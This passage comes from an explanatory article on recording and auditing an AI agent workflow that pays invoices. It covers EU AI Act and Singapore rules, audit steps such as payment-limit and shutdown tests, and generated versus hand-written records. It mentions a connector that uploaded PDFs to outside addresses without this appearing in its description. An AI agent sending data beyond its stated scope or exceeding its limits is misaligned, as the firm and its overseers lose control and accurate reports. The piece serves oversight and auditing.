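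A good record can also help with later changes. The Act treats an update as a substantial modification only if the provider didn't plan for it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that AI systems change frequently and that the EU's AI Office is still writing guidelines on this rule. A firm that expects to replace the model in a high-risk workflow every few months should therefore describe and assess those changes in advance.

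Responsibility is harder to assign when agents from several companies work together. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* points out that different companies then make the design and deployment decisions. Smith's *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the draft standards only partly address transparency across chains of such agents, or behaviour that drifts while an agent runs.

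Singapore launched a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it in May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. The payment limits, named deputy and test results in the manager's record cover much of this. The framework also covers agents supplied by others. It is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

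### How an outsider would check the record

An audit works better when it starts with the running workflow, because an auditor who starts with the record will tend to check only what the manager thought to write down. The auditor can request each connector's tool list, compare the tools and hashes with the record, and spend a few days monitoring which outside addresses the office computer contacts. This monitoring would have revealed the PDF uploads.

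Next, the auditor picks some payments from the bank statement, which is useful because nobody at the firm wrote it. The auditor looks for the invoice, the order and the trace behind each payment, which can reveal payments that nobody can explain. The auditor also picks some invoices from the mailbox and finds out what happened to them, because the workflow may have lost some.

The auditor then tries to break the limits on a copy of the workflow that uses a stand-in for the payment tool. A request to pay £2,001 should go to the manager. If six invoices for £1,900 arrive on one day, the software should block the sixth, because it would bring the total to £11,400. A call to the removed tool for editing vendor entries should fail. The auditor must also confirm that the live workflow has the same settings as the copy. Otherwise, these results will be weak evidence of how the workflow handles real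 payments.

The test results need checking with new invoices, since the manager may have adjusted the workflow to suit the old ones. Suppose the auditor tries 60 ordinary invoices and the workflow handles 54 correctly, or 90%, compared with the 98 out of 100 on record. The two tests then found eight errors, six of them in the auditor's smaller batch. If the workflow were equally reliable in both tests, that batch would contain at least six of the eight errors only about 3% of the time. A part may have changed since November, or the manager's test may have been too easy, but either way the firm shouldn't keep quoting 98%.

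Finally, the auditor asks the deputy to switch the workflow off without help from the manager. If the deputy doesn't know where the payment tool's settings are, the last entry in the record is of little use.

Some questions may remain open. The auditor can test the accounting provider's tools only from outside, unless the provider agrees to share more. It may also be unclear who made a payment. If the agent uses the manager's login, the provider's log will contain the manager's name whether the manager or the agent clicked "pay".

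This is partly a problem of missing standards. People usually get broad, lasting access after a slow approval, while agents need narrow access that someone can grant quickly and revoke easily. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* (October 2026), developers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Solo.io called identity the biggest unresolved problem and agreed that the necessary standards don't fully exist yet. NIST, the US standards agency, is working on standards and identity for agents. Until those standards are ready, the manager can create a separate account for the records agent, with permission only to look up vendors and make payments.

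### Written by hand or generated by software

Critics of such records say they soon go out of date, or that firms write them mainly for show. There is good evidence for the first complaint. Ghumare, who wrote an early guide to A2A, admits that almost everything in the 2025 guides is now wrong in its details. For example, the card has moved to a different address, and it now contains a list of connection options instead of a single web address. Google Cloud's list of card fields still includes the single address, perhaps because its service uses the older version. Padilla tested live servers and found that listings of connectors can go out of date within days.

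The evidence that firms write for show is less direct. The Index found that developers share far more about product features than about safety. Other agents read the skills on an agent card to decide where to send work, and Ghumare considers the examples there "closer to product copy than to documentation". The AI Act gives firms another reason to choose their words carefully, because a system's intended purpose depends partly on its sales materials and instructions. WSGR Data Advisor therefore advises providers to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses. That is reasonable legal advice, but a purpose statement written to follow it may not describe how people actually use the system.

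Generating the record from the workflow itself helps keep it accurate. Every night, a program can list the parts, versions, tools and limits, and add the results and date of the latest test. Software that depends on an entry also helps keep that entry accurate. For example, if an agent's card doesn't offer push notifications, A2A requires the agent to reject requests for them with a specific error, but nothing similar happens when a skill's description is wrong.

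But a generated record contains only what the program can detect. The program would have missed the PDF uploads if it had relied on the connector's description. The manager still has to write down what the firm wants the workflow to do, why a rule exists and who should answer the phone, because the program can't determine these.

The manager should also write down the limits by hand, even though a program can read them from the settings. Suppose someone raises the payment limit from £2,000 to £20,000. A record generated from the settings will correctly show £20,000, and nobody reading it will see anything wrong. If the manager's own page still has £2,000, the program can detect the difference and stop all payments until someone explains it.
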